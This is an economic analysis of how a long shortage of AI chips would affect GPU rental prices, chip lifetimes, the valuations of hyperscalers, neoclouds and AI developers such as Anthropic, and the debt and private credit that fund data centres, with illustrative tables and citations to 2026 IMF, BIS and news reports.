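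H100 rents rose further in the second half of the year, though measures differ on how far. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports a price of $3.28 an hour on the trading platform Ornn in early September, up 22% from a month before after large swings. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by mid-October the median advertised price across 36 listings was $3.53, well above what neocloud customers actually paid. The gap arises partly because most computing time is sold under private contracts of six months or more, and list prices follow those contracts with a delay. *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* (SemiAnalysis) describes an hourly index that tries to address this by blending quotes from clouds and marketplaces with surveys of contract prices.

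In November Kress told investors that customers were renewing leases on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, at up to twice the original price. In the spring SemiAnalysis had found customers renewing H100 contracts at the price agreed two or three years earlier, some of them until 2028. Even an unchanged price was remarkable, because most observers had expected the chips to lose value quickly.

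This happened while chip supply was still growing, so rents would probably go much higher if it stopped. The longer buyers expected high rents to last, the more the chips would be worth. MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* discusses the argument that computing time is "backwardated", meaning it costs more now than buyers will agree to pay for later delivery, because they expect the price to fall. A chip that earns double for six months is worth only a little more. If nobody knew when new chips would come, customers would also bid up the price of long contracts, which would raise the value of the chips.

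A drought would also lengthen a chip's working life. With nothing better on sale, owners would keep a chip until its rent no longer covered power, space and upkeep, and that point would come later than usual. Suppose a chip rents for $2.00 an hour in its first year, better chips push the rent down by 30% each year, and running it costs $0.50 an hour. In the right-hand column, a two-year drought begins after the chip's second year and keeps the rent from falling, but doesn't raise it.

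| Year of the chip's life | Hourly rent, normal supply | Hourly rent, drought in years 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| 2 | $1.40 | $1.40 |
| 3 | $0.98 | $1.40 |
| 4 | $0.69 | $1.40 |
| 5 | $0.48, retired | $0.98 |
| 6 | | $0.69 |
| 7 | | $0.48, retired |

With the drought, the chip works for six years instead of four. From the third year on, its yearly margins over running costs add up to $2.47 for each hour of daily use, nearly four times the $0.67 without the drought, even though the rent never rises.

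Physical wear would offset some of this gain. MBI Deep Dives quotes a study of operating data in which identical GPUs lost value at rates that differed by 30 to 45% from one customer to another, so a heavily used chip might not reach its sixth year. Rents for old chips might also fall by much more than 30% a year once supply recovered. Nvidia's engineers would presumably keep designing chips while the fabs were down, and the first new ones on sale could be two generations ahead of anything installed.

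Longer chip lives would also raise reported profits. A company that pays 60 for a chip records a yearly cost of 15 if it expects the chip to last four years, or 10 if it expects six. It spends the same cash upfront either way. The short seller Michael Burry argued in 2025 that large technology companies were inflating their profits by assuming that AI chips would last too long. A chip shortage would make those assumptions easier to defend.

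### Companies that own chips

Hyperscalers resemble the first company in the valuation example because they have large earnings that do not depend on a growing stock of chips. In the third quarter of 2026, the division that includes search and advertising brought in $96.3 billion of Alphabet's $127.6 billion revenue, and the cloud division earned $11.1 billion of Alphabet's $40.6 billion operating profit (정, 2026, *알파벳, 2분기 연속 잉여현금흐름 적자...시간외 10%대 급락*). A drought would stop most of the cloud division's expansion, but people would still use Google's search engine.

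Alphabet's cash flow would improve at first. If its capex had been 42% lower that quarter, as in the drought example for a typical budget, its cash shortfall of about $9 billion would have been a surplus of about $12.5 billion. Investors who disliked the spending might welcome the change, at least until cloud growth slowed. But Alphabet's earnings would also suffer if other AI companies lost value, because it owns shares in Anthropic and SpaceX. A fall in the value of these stakes cut its third-quarter earnings from $2.67 a share to $2.12.

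S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) found in March that demand for AI capacity at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, from both customers and the companies' own products, exceeded supply. In a long shortage, customers and in-house products would compete for the same chips. A hyperscaler that rented out more of its chips would collect the extra income from scarcity in cash, while one that kept them for its own services would have to earn at least as much from those services to justify the choice.

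Neoclouds own the same chips but have much less other business to support them. According to SemiAnalysis, those with short contracts and many H100s gain most from rising rents because they can raise their prices soonest. TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* reports that shares in the neocloud Nebius rose by more than 9% before the market opened, after it announced price increases of 17 to 21% for its Nvidia chips from 1 October. But the largest deals run for four or five years at an agreed price, because lenders prefer predictable income. If rents rise during those deals, the customer benefits until the contract ends.

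Higher rents have not reliably helped neocloud shares, even in a shortage. In the spring of 2026, CoreWeave, Nebius and the data-centre operator IREN traded near the bottom of their six-to-twelve-month range. SemiAnalysis attributes this to investors' fear of an eventual glut. Much of a neocloud's value also lies in data centres it has yet to fill. If it runs one unit of chips, investors expect four in two years, and it gets no more, rents would have to quadruple to bring in the revenue they expected. Its loan repayments would fall due in the meantime.

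### Can revenue grow on the same chips?

An AI developer's revenue from a fixed stock of chips can be broken into four factors:

revenue = compute × share of it that serves customers × output per unit of compute × price of output.

Developers usually measure output in tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes. A chip shortage holds the first factor, computing power, constant, so any growth must come from the other three.

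Output per unit of compute has been rising fast. In May 2026 Nvidia said that software improvements had raised the throughput of its GB300 system 2.7 times in six months and cut the cost of each token by 60%. Microsoft has reported a fourfold gain for its Copilot assistants. Both companies have a commercial interest in reporting large gains, and the GB300 was new, so engineers were still learning to use it. In a long shortage there would be no new systems to tune, so the gains would probably shrink after the first year or so.

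Extra output is valuable only if customers want it. On Nvidia's November call, Kress said that token prices had fallen by nearly 60% since May. OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, was processing 3.5 times as many tokens as three months before. Even if the whole price fall happened in those three months, total spending on tokens would have risen by 40% (3.5 × 0.4 = 1.4). OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, but this demand suggests that a developer with a fixed number of chips could use better software to produce more tokens and sell them without cutting its prices.

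Developers can also move chips from training new models to inference, which means running finished models for customers. S&P Global notes that training is seen as the larger use of AI computing today and that inference should overtake it by the end of the decade. If a developer spends 60% of its compute on training and experiments and moves half of that to inference, its capacity for serving customers rises from 40% to 70% of the total, a gain of 75%. It can do this only once or twice before it can no longer build the next model.

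The third possibility is for AI companies to charge more. SemiAnalysis argues that AI tools return five to ten times what users pay for them, so prices could rise a long way before demand fell much. That estimate draws on its own staff's heavy use of programming tools, and SemiAnalysis says that people in most large companies have barely noticed such tools. Customers with less valuable uses would leave first. Higher prices would still raise revenue as long as other customers replaced them and the chips stayed in use.

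Anthropic's growth in early 2026 suggests how much these factors can do together. SemiAnalysis puts its annualised revenue at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and more than $30 billion about a quarter later. At the growth rate Epoch AI estimates, the world's compute increases by about 35% in a quarter. Anthropic may well have added chips faster than that, but the rental market had almost sold out, so it is unlikely to have tripled its capacity in three months. It probably earned much more from each chip than before. A company that has already raised its revenue per chip this much has less room to raise it further.

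Two sets of made-up but plausible figures show the range of results over a two-year drought.

| Factor | Cautious case | Favourable case | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 1.0× | 1.0× | The drought |
| Share serving customers | 1.2× | 1.5× | Nothing left for training |
| Output per unit of compute | 1.5× | 4.0× | Easy improvements run out |
| Price of output | 0.8× | 1.25× | What customers gain from AI |
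| Revenue | 1.4× | 7.5× | |

In the cautious case, customers lose interest in models that have stopped improving, and developers cut prices to retain those customers. Revenue still grows by about 20% a year. In the favourable case, revenue multiplies by 2.7 each year. That would be extraordinary for most companies but is slower than Anthropic's growth in early 2026. Investors who had also expected more compute could still be disappointed.

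A developer that rents its chips can also earn more revenue without making more profit. Suppose it earns 100, pays 60 for compute and 20 for everything else, and keeps 20. If its rent doubles when its contract is renewed, it has to raise prices by 60% to keep the same profit. A developer with a long contract at the old rent would not have to raise its prices, but could do so anyway because its rivals had to.

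### Does better software need more chips?

Efficiency research needs computing time for experiments, but the gains that matter most for serving customers may not slow much during a chip shortage. Rewriting the software that schedules requests or moves data around a chip requires testing, but seldom a large training run. New training methods are harder to find with limited computing power, because a method that works on a small model can fail on a large one.

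Whitfill, Snodin and Becker study this problem in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes at a given success rate. In their theory, the time horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and progress in algorithms depends on spending on compute. Because compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they derive that the two growth rates should be proportional. Halving the growth in compute would therefore halve the growth in capability and cause long delays to some milestones.

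Taken literally, the result implies that progress would eventually stop if compute stopped growing. That goes beyond the evidence, which comes only from years when compute was growing. The theory also assumes that AI systems cannot improve their own software fast enough to make up for missing chips. If they can, a chip shortage would slow capability growth by less than proportionality implies.

The two effects are hard to separate in the evidence from 2026 because efficiency improved quickly while developers were also adding chips. Subhani attributes the companies' refusal to spend less to their belief in scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and the resources used to build it. Subhani also calls computing capacity the most important driver of both capability and competitive advantage. A developer whose computing power stopped growing would therefore face a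 trade-off. Moving chips from research to serving customers would bring in revenue at once, but it would reduce the chance of finding the improvements that next year's revenue depends on.

### AI developers and the value of Anthropic

Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading, 19 November 2026, at a price that valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. At a discount rate of 8%, a company with no growth would have to earn $140 billion in profit every year to be worth that much. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $30 billion in the spring and has presumably risen a good deal since, but only part of revenue is profit, so nearly all of the valuation must come from expected growth.

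AI companies' values can change greatly without any interruption in chip supply. Fortune reported that Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price within a week and stood about 45% above it by 4 December. These prices imply that the company's value rose from less than $1.5 trillion to about $2.2 trillion, a gain of some $700 billion, in little more than two weeks. Estimates of how a chip shortage would affect company values need to be compared with swings of that size.

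As a first estimate, if a three-year shortage delayed all of a developer's profits by three years without reducing them, the company's value would fall by 21% at a discount rate of 8%, or by 34% at the 15% that investors might demand from a riskier company. For a company worth $1.75 trillion, that is a loss of roughly $360 billion to $600 billion, not counting any operating losses during the delay.

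Two things could make the loss smaller. Revenue could keep growing on the installed chips, for the reasons given above. A developer with plenty of compute would also be safer from newcomers, who could not buy enough chips to train a competing model. Anthropic might benefit in both ways, since it has committed to use 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium chips and made similar pledges to Google and Microsoft, according to S&P Global.

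But a contract for computing power is worth little during a chip shortage unless the chips are already running. A cloud company cannot supply capacity it planned to build with chips that never arrived, and it may reserve the capacity it does have for its own products first. Two developers with equal revenue and equally large contracts could therefore have very different values, depending on how much of the promised capacity existed when deliveries stopped. A smaller developer with little revenue and no long contract would be in the same position as the loss-making company in the valuation example, and would need new money from investors just when it had lost its means of growing.

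### Two falls in share prices in autumn 2026

Investors have never had to value companies during a long shortage of AI chips, but they have reacted to related news. After Alphabet reported its results in October, its shares closed 12.64% lower on the 29th, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026), and Subhani puts the loss of market value at $500 billion. Gerut's *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (2026) gives the quarter's cash shortfall as $9.1 billion. The loss of market value was more than 50 times that amount, so investors must have changed their minds about many later years as well. In the valuation example, raising the discount rate from 8% to 8.6% would produce a fall of the same size.

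Alphabet also reported its second consecutive quarter of negative free cash flow, and its revenue and earnings per share missed forecasts. The Irish Times' *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss* (2026) attributed the lower revenue to weakness in search. The episode shows that investors can punish a company for buying a great many chips. They would not necessarily reward a company that could buy none, because Alphabet's shareholders were objecting to the cost of growth, and a chip shortage would eliminate the growth as well as the cost.

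One week later, on 5 November, the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks 30 large chip companies, fell 12.2%. Sean (2026), in *SOX plunges 12.2% as midterm backlash hits AI chip demand timing*, calls it the steepest one-day fall since March 2020. International Business Times' *Semiconductor Plunged in Thursday's Market Rout* (2026) puts the drop at 12.25%. *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, compares the losses of different companies.

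| Company | Main exposure to AI | Fall on 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Sells new chips | 17% |
| Nvidia | Sells new chips | 9% |
| Nebius | Rents out chips, plans many more | 15% |
| CoreWeave | Rents out chips, plans many more | 10% |
| Microsoft | Owns chips and other large businesses | 3.6% |
| Alphabet and Amazon | Own chips and other large businesses | 2.2% each |

Tech stocks fell because voters in the US midterm elections two days earlier had backed candidates and ballot measures that sought to limit the building of data centres. Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, quotes Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, as saying that building in the United States was "going to be harder". The analyst Dan Ives now expected growth in capital spending to peak in 2027 rather than in 2028 or 2029, but still expected the largest technology companies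 to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put about 30% of the US capacity planned for 2028 at risk.

The ranking in the table fits the reasoning about growth value. Companies that depend on future installations lost several times as much as those with large established businesses. A long chip shortage would probably produce a similar gap between Nvidia and Alphabet, because it would also prevent new installations.

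In other respects, late data centres are a poor proxy for missing chips. Refusing a data centre a permit in Texas reduces demand for chips, and Sean points out that a chipmaker cannot yet record revenue from a processor waiting in a warehouse for a building to be finished. If enough buildings are late, chips pile up and their prices fall, whereas a chip shortage would raise prices. A fall in Samsung's or Intel's shares on news of delayed buildings would therefore be no guide to how those shares would move if TSMC stopped production.

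A drought would also reach further and take effect sooner than the American restrictions. The restrictions leave companies free to build in other countries, which Powell McCormick said every hyperscaler was considering, while a drought would affect them everywhere. A drought would stop deliveries within months, whereas the threatened buildings were mostly due in later years. The election also brought the prospect of stricter AI rules as well as limits on building, and higher interest rates had already made it harder for neoclouds to raise money, so no one can attribute the whole fall to the expected delays.

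Delays to new data centres make installed chips scarcer, just as a chip shortage would, and that ought to have helped owners such as CoreWeave. But shares in CoreWeave and Nebius had lost half their value or more since 6 October, even though customers were renewing old leases at higher prices. Investors evidently gave more weight to the companies' borrowing and unfinished projects than to the rising value of their installed chips.

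Chip shares had been falling for some time too. Sean calculates that the index closed on 5 November about 38% below its June peak, although rents for H100s had risen sharply in the late summer. Later that month, The Information's *AI Stocks' Big Worry* named a glut of chips as the danger on investors' minds. Investors who fear a glut have probably put little value on the protection that owning chips would give in a shortage, so some owners of installed compute could gain a lot in the first weeks of a real shortage, even as the sellers of new chips collapsed.

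## Would credit fail before chips returned?

More and more AI construction relies on debt, and a company that borrowed to build data centres owes interest on fixed dates even if it can't get chips. A shortage could therefore bankrupt some builders before new fabs opened, and their lenders would share the loss. Companies that pay for data centres out of profits could stop building and resume when chips returned.

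### Who pays for the data centres

In its April 2026 *Global Financial Stability Report*, the IMF (International Monetary Fund) used an estimate by the bank Morgan Stanley of who would pay for $2.9 trillion of data-centre spending through 2028.

| Source of money | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' own cash flow | $1,400 billion | 48% |
| Private credit | $800 billion | 28% |
| Private equity, venture capital and sovereign funds | $350 billion | 12% |
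| Corporate bonds | $200 billion | 7% |
| Securitised loans | $150 billion | 5% |

Private credit is lending by investment funds and other nonbanks, which negotiate terms directly with the borrower. Securitised loans are loans or leases that a bank has packaged into bonds. The market for data centre securitisations is still small, with $46 billion of sales since 2018.

Morgan Stanley made the estimate in July 2025, and its figure for bonds already looks much too low. By April 2026 hyperscalers had sold more than $100 billion of bonds in little over a year, half of what the bank expected them to sell in four years. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, describes bonds as the hyperscalers' main source of financing. Stan (2026), in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*, reports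 that hyperscalers now issue 10% of the world's investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider unlikely to default. Their share was below 1% in 2024.

The IMF's April projection for total spending has become outdated just as quickly. The IMF projected $3.4 trillion of AI capex through 2029, with 70% of that, or about $2.4 trillion, coming from hyperscalers. If the four largest hyperscalers only repeated their 2026 plans each year, they would spend $2.9 trillion between 2026 and 2029, though some of that would go on things other than AI.

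A long chip shortage would reduce new borrowing, because a company that can't buy chips doesn't need to borrow for them. Hyperscalers could also afford the interest on their existing debt. The ten the IMF studied owe about $800 billion. At 5% interest, that would cost $40 billion a year, roughly what Alphabet alone earned in operating profit in the third quarter of 2026. Their position is getting weaker, though. The IMF described hyperscalers' free cash flow as high in April, but by October found it was falling fast.

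Much of what hyperscalers owe does not count as debt. When a hyperscaler agrees to rent a data centre that another company is still building, US accounting rules keep the lease off its balance sheet until the lease begins. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) cites a figure from the rating agency Moody's that puts such commitments at $662 billion for five hyperscalers, equal to 113% of their adjusted debt. The landlord is often a separate company that investors set up for a single site, and that company does the borrowing.

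AI hardware lasts only four to six years, so data center tenants prefer short leases. Investors in the building want protection in case the tenant leaves, so the tenant may guarantee that the property will be worth an agreed amount when the lease ends. Meta has given one such guarantee for $28 billion, without recording it as a liability. During a chip shortage, a hall full of chips would be valuable, but an empty one might be worth less than the guaranteed amount. If the hall was finished on time, the tenant would usually have to start paying rent even if it had no chips to put inside. If the builder was late, the tenant would owe no rent, and the builder's lenders would have to wait to be paid.

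Private credit has grown quickly as a source of money for AI. In May, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial regulators, estimated in its *Report on Vulnerabilities in Private Credit* (2026) that the market was worth $1.5 to $2 trillion at the end of 2024. The $800 billion that Morgan Stanley expects private credit to put into data centres equals 40 to 53% of that. This comparison is loose because the FSB counts only loans to medium-sized companies, while data-centre finance includes other kinds. AI companies accounted for 34% of private credit deals in 2025, twice their average share over the previous five years. The average fund still has little money in AI, so losses would fall mainly on the funds that specialise in it.

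Neoclouds borrow against their chips. The lender can seize the chips if the neocloud defaults, but it normally expects to be repaid from the rent a customer has agreed to pay over several years. Stan reports that neoclouds have more debt and less profit than hyperscalers, and that the IMF considers them a possible weak link.

### Money that goes round in circles

In circular financing, a supplier funds a customer who then buys the supplier's products. For example, a chipmaker might buy shares in an AI developer that has promised to buy its chips. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) summarises the IMF's review of 14 such deals since 2023. Investors put in about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion of future revenue. According to Stan, the companies receiving the money hold about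 $320 billion of the debt, and a handful of them account for most of the financing and the promised revenue.

Circular financing is still growing. EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Warns AI Financing Loop Tops $1 Trillion, Risks Growth* reports that by mid-November the IMF put the total at just over $1 trillion, about two-thirds of it debt.

The debt had received little attention before the IMF added it up. Jason Wu of the IMF told 葛 (2026), in *专访IMF全球市场分析部助理主管*, that if a company that received the money does badly, its investors lose on their shares, its debts become hard to repay and its suppliers lose expected orders. The IMF calls this "wrong-way risk" because the investment loses value just as the revenue meant to justify it falls.

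In a chip shortage, the orders would instead fail because the supplier had no chips to deliver, even if the customer had plenty of money and eager users. Depending on the contract, the customer could keep the cash it had set aside for chips, while the supplier would lose the sale. The customer would still have to pay its debts, but without the growth it had expected.

The strongest companies in the chain would therefore take some of the first losses. Tom's Hardware's *AI sector wipeout risks global financial contagion, IMF report warns* notes that the IMF separates "core" AI companies from the rest, and assumes that the core includes chipmakers such as TSMC and Nvidia, which have sold most of their production years in advance. Advance orders protect a chipmaker from a small drop in demand, but not if its factories stop.

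Investors would find it hard to work out which lenders had claims on which assets. Quartz (2026) reports that in June the BIS criticised the poor disclosure of these deals and warned that companies might pledge the same asset to more than one lender. If chips became scarce, two lenders could each believe that the same valuable servers secured their loans.

Share prices also tie these companies together. The IMF studied seven listed companies at the centre of circular financing, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle. Their shares rose by about 12% on average in the last four months of 2025, after removing the effect of the wider market. The IMF attributes seven of those 12 percentage points to gains in one company's shares raising the others. If a company had no chips to sell, the same link could pull down the shares of a partner that owned plenty.

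### The IMF's obsolescence scenario in reverse

The IMF's April report includes a scenario in which hyperscalers' equipment becomes obsolete much sooner than their accounts assume. Its economists divided the value of ten hyperscalers' property and equipment, including buildings, by their yearly depreciation and got an average life of about seven years. The IMF warns that advanced chips could be obsolete within two years. The scenario assumes an average life of three years for all property and equipment combined.

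A shorter life raises depreciation, the yearly cost that a company records for its equipment:

depreciation as a share of revenue = (fixed assets ÷ revenue) ÷ useful life.

The ten companies' fixed assets equal 46% of their yearly revenue. If those assets last seven years, annual depreciation is 46 ÷ 7 = 6.6% of revenue, and if they last three years, it is 46 ÷ 3 = 15.3%. The difference is close to nine percentage points, and the IMF's model gives a fall in operating profit margins of slightly more than nine points. If fixed assets grew to equal a full year's revenue, a three-year life would eliminate operating profit.

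The companies would also have to replace their equipment more often. If they borrowed all the extra money, their debt would rise from $800 billion to more than $1 trillion. The yearly cost of insuring that debt against default, which ranges from 0.2 to 1.6%, would rise by about 0.6 percentage points. The IMF considers this a risk to the companies' business rather than an immediate threat to the financial system.

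A shortage would reverse the central assumption, because old chips become obsolete when better ones go on sale. If two years without new chips lengthened the average chip's life from seven years to nine, depreciation would fall from 6.6% to 5.1% of revenue. Profit margins would rise by about 1.5 percentage points, far less than the nine points they lose in the IMF's scenario. The higher profit would not give companies any more cash to repay lenders, so they would benefit much more from not having to borrow for replacements.

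The problem in the IMF's scenario could return when the shortage ended. Chips that owners had kept past their usual retirement would quickly lose value, and every owner would want to buy replacements in the same year. Hyperscalers might need to borrow more in the first year of recovery than in any year of the shortage.

### A $10 billion loan with a third of the chips

A neocloud borrows $10 billion at 10%, so it owes $1 billion a year in interest. It plans to spend $6 billion on chips and $4 billion on buildings and power. With all the chips working, it would collect $3.2 billion a year in rent and spend $0.8 billion on running costs. The remaining $2.4 billion would cover the interest 2.4 times.

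Then a shortage starts, and only a third of the chips arrive. The neocloud's income before interest falls to $0.8 billion. Whether it can pay its lender now depends on how much of the loan it has drawn. The last column of the table also includes repayment of the principal in equal yearly payments over six years.

| Case | Amount drawn | Yearly interest | Income before interest | Interest cover | Cover of interest and repayments |
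|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the chips arrive | $10.0bn | $1.00bn | $2.4bn | 2.4 | 1.05 |
| A third arrive, and it has drawn everything | $10.0bn | $1.00bn | $0.8bn | 0.8 | 0.35 |
| A third arrive, and it has finished the buildings | $6.0bn | $0.60bn | $0.8bn | 1.3 | 0.58 |
| A third arrive, and it draws only as chips do | $3.3bn | $0.33bn | $0.8bn | 2.4 | 1.05 |

In the worst case, the neocloud has paid the supplier in advance for all its chips, so it has spent $4 billion on chips that never came. It is then $0.2 billion a year short of what it needs to pay even the interest. If it can recover the advance payment and use it to repay the lender, it moves to the third case in the table, where it can at least pay the interest. The refund terms in its supply contract may therefore matter as much as anything in the loan agreement.

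Drawing the loan only as chips arrive keeps the debt in proportion to the income, which protects the neocloud well as long as someone else pays for the buildings. A company that builds its own halls must pay for them before it can install any chips, so its position would be closer to the third case. The example also assumes that costs fall in line with the number of chips. If the empty halls cost $0.2 billion a year in guards, taxes and power contracts, interest cover in the third case would fall from 1.3 to exactly 1.

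In the worst case, the neocloud could pay the interest if it raised the rent on every chip by 19%. If half its chips were on fixed-price contracts, market rents would have to rise by 38%. One-year H100 rents rose by that much between October 2025 and March 2026. To make the principal repayments as well, the neocloud would have to multiply the rent on every chip by 2.4.

Scarcity would also raise the value of the chips the lender could seize. In the third case, the lender is owed $6 billion, secured by chips that cost $2 billion and buildings that cost $4 billion. Suppose the half-empty buildings sell for half their cost. At normal chip prices, the lender would get back $4 billion and lose a third of its money. If chip prices had doubled, it would get back all $6 billion.

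A lender in this position might do better by seizing the borrower's chips during the shortage and selling them to a hyperscaler than by waiting for the shortage to end. The borrower needs new chips to finish building its business, but their arrival would lower the price of the old ones. A shortage could therefore cause many neoclouds to default while costing their best-protected lenders little. Shareholders, and lenders with no claim on the chips, would bear most of the loss.

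### How long lenders could wait

Whether a neocloud outlasted the shortage could depend on whether its lender postponed repayments. Suppose the neocloud has $1 billion of cash when the drought begins. In the worst case, the cash could cover the missing interest for five years if the lender postponed all repayments, but it would last eight months if the lender postponed none. In the third case, where the neocloud has finished the buildings, the cash would last about 21 months with repayments, just short of the two years that define a hardware drought.

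Some lenders would have trouble waiting out a long shortage. The IMF tested a group of American business development companies, which are funds that lend to mid-sized firms and let investors withdraw some of their money each quarter. If investors took out 5% a quarter under mild stress, the funds could pay them for nine to 11 quarters. Under a moderate shock, in which the funds could not find new sources of cash, they would run out after five to seven quarters, or less than two years. The IMF expects the cash to run out sooner in a severe shock, when borrowers would use up the credit lines the funds had promised them.

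Funds that allow regular withdrawals hold only about a fifth of direct loans, and most private credit funds lock up their investors' money for years. But investors were already withdrawing money in 2026, when chips were still plentiful enough for the industry to grow. The New Arab reported that spring that Blue Owl, Ares, Apollo, Blackstone and KKR had all limited withdrawals from private credit funds. A limit keeps cash in the fund, but a manager who has just imposed one is unlikely to make large new loans to a company without chips.

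Borrowers could make the problem worse by drawing on their credit early out of fear. Vamvakidis and Wu point out that direct-lending funds have promised some customers credit on demand, and that those customers would use it when conditions tightened. A neocloud might borrow all the cash it could at the first news of a blockade, which would leave it closer to the worst case in the example. Loans that pay out only when chips are delivered would prevent this, but a general credit line would not.

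Construction loans could come due before any chips arrived. Banks usually lend money to build a data centre, and the owner later replaces that loan with a longer one, repaid from the rent. An owner with an empty building would struggle to get the longer loan. The FSB similarly warns that electricity shortages could delay or cancel projects and lead to credit losses. A chip shortage would delay the same projects, but it would also remove another risk the FSB lists, that companies build more data centres than anyone needs.

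Banks look better able to cope. The FSB's members could identify about $220 billion of credit lines from banks to private credit funds, and commercial data suggest the true figure could be more than twice that. Either amount is small next to the banks' assets. In the IMF's October stress test, which was not about chips, global banks remained resilient overall, but banks holding 22% of the industry's assets fell below the regulators' capital limits. A year earlier the share was 18%. Losses on AI alone would probably not cause a banking crisis, though they could worsen one that a war had started.

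### An AI crash is a different shock

In June 2026 Bloomberg Economics modelled what would happen if the AI boom ended suddenly. It assumed that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by 20% and that companies paused data centre construction. It estimated that world output would be about $1.6 trillion, or a little over 1%, lower in the first year.

In that scenario, investors decide that AI will earn less than they had hoped, so they sell their shares and companies stop building. Chip factories keep working, so computing time would get cheaper, whereas a chip shortage would raise its price.

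In the loan example, if all the neocloud's chips had arrived but a loss of confidence halved rents, its revenue would fall to $1.6 billion. After running costs, it would have $0.8 billion left to pay $1 billion of interest. That interest cover of 0.8 is the same as in the worst case of the drought, but the lender's security would be worth less. If chips and buildings both sold for half their cost, the lender would recover $5 billion of its $10 billion. In the drought, it could get $6 billion by selling the few installed chips for $4 billion, double their old price, and the buildings for $2 billion, plus whatever the supplier refunded of the $4 billion paid in advance.

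The two halves of Bloomberg's scenario also don't match a chip shortage equally well. Construction would probably fall more gradually than in the scenario, and share prices might fall by 20% or more after a war but by much less after an earthquake. The $1.6 trillion figure leaves out what would happen to makers of cars, phones and medical equipment if they lost their chips along with the AI companies. It is a poor estimate of what losing Taiwan's factories would cost, though it is useful for estimating how much the world economy depends on optimism about AI.

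A chip shortage could still cause lenders and investors to lose confidence suddenly. If one neocloud failed, its creditors might refuse to lend to the others, even to those with plenty of chips. Investors have also borrowed heavily to buy shares. According to Stan, hedge funds' share positions and other investors' margin loans together now equal about 15% of the yearly output of advanced economies. Wu told 葛 that a fall in AI shares could remain an ordinary market event, and would threaten financial stability only if investors with borrowed money amplified it.

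### Three ways to lose the same chips

An earthquake, an export ban or a war could remove most of the world's supply of new AI chips. Lenders would react very differently to each, because their decisions depend on much more than chip supply.

| Cause | Likely effect on interest rates | Likely effect on trade | Likely effect on investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake in Taiwan | Small, and central banks could cut rates | Most goods other than chips keep moving | Nervous until repair dates look reliable |
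| Ban on chip exports | Higher if retaliation raises prices | Falls in the goods that each side restricts | Prices move with every round of talks |
| War over Taiwan | Higher at first if energy and goods become dearer, lower if a deep recession follows | Shipping in East Asia and trade between the US and China collapse | Sell most risky assets at once |

Interest rates matter because few neoclouds could survive a drought without new loans. In the third case of the loan example, the neocloud has $0.8 billion of income and pays 10% interest on $6 billion. If it had to replace the loan at 13%, its interest bill would rise from $0.6 billion to $0.78 billion, almost all of its income. A war that interrupted energy supplies would probably raise the rate, though an earthquake might not. Wu attributes more than half of the rise in government bond yields since the start of the Middle East war to energy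 prices, and companies' borrowing costs tend to rise with those yields.

Investors would also find it harder to offset losses on shares than they once did. Between 2000 and 2019, government bonds in the largest advanced economies usually gained value when shares fell. Since 2020 the two have tended to fall together in bad times, which the IMF links to more frequent supply shocks. A chip shortage would be another. An insurance company that lost money on both its shares and its government bonds would be less willing to lend to a data centre, whatever the centre's prospects.

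The cause of a shortage would also affect how well lenders could predict its length. Engineers can inspect a damaged fab and estimate how long repairs will take. The length of an export ban is harder to estimate because it depends on negotiations. A ban might end the day after a lender wrote off its loan, so lenders would have a reason to give borrowers more time, at least at first. A war could destroy the fabs and leave no one able to say when rebuilding might start.

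A war over Taiwan would cost far more than a collapse of the AI boom. In January 2024, Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war would cost about $10 trillion, or 10% of world output, in the first year, and that a blockade without a war would cost about 5%. It put the US loss in a war at 6.7% of US output, almost identical to the 2026 estimate of 6.6% in Insurance Journal. These figures depend on many assumptions about how long the fighting lasts and which countries join in, so they are not precise to a tenth of a percent. But the estimated cost of a war is about six times the $1.6 trillion in Bloomberg's AI scenario.

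AI spending is also small compared with what the US would lose in a war. Even if all American business investment in computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre shells stopped, the direct loss would be at most 2.5% of US output. Most of the damage from a war would come from lost trade, disruption to industries that need chips of any kind, and panic in financial markets.

In a war, AI companies would lose access to credit partly for reasons that had nothing to do with AI. A hyperscaler might keep its spare cash in case its advertisers or cloud customers failed. If an earthquake had caused the shortage instead, the same company could lend that cash to its suppliers or buy a struggling neocloud. Two shortages that removed the same number of chips could therefore leave the industry with very different amounts of private money.

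### What the closure of Hormuz tested

The war in the Middle East is a partial test. It closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, raised energy prices and pushed up interest rates while AI companies were borrowing more than ever. In April the IMF warned that AI investment could slow significantly if the conflict persisted. It thought a slowdown would lower the value of companies that relied on circular financing, but at the time it expected only a modest effect on financial stability.

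South Korea's main share index, which is heavily weighted toward chipmakers, fell by 12% in a single day early in the conflict. The IMF cites reports that funds using borrowed money made the fall worse, because their rules force them to sell after prices drop.

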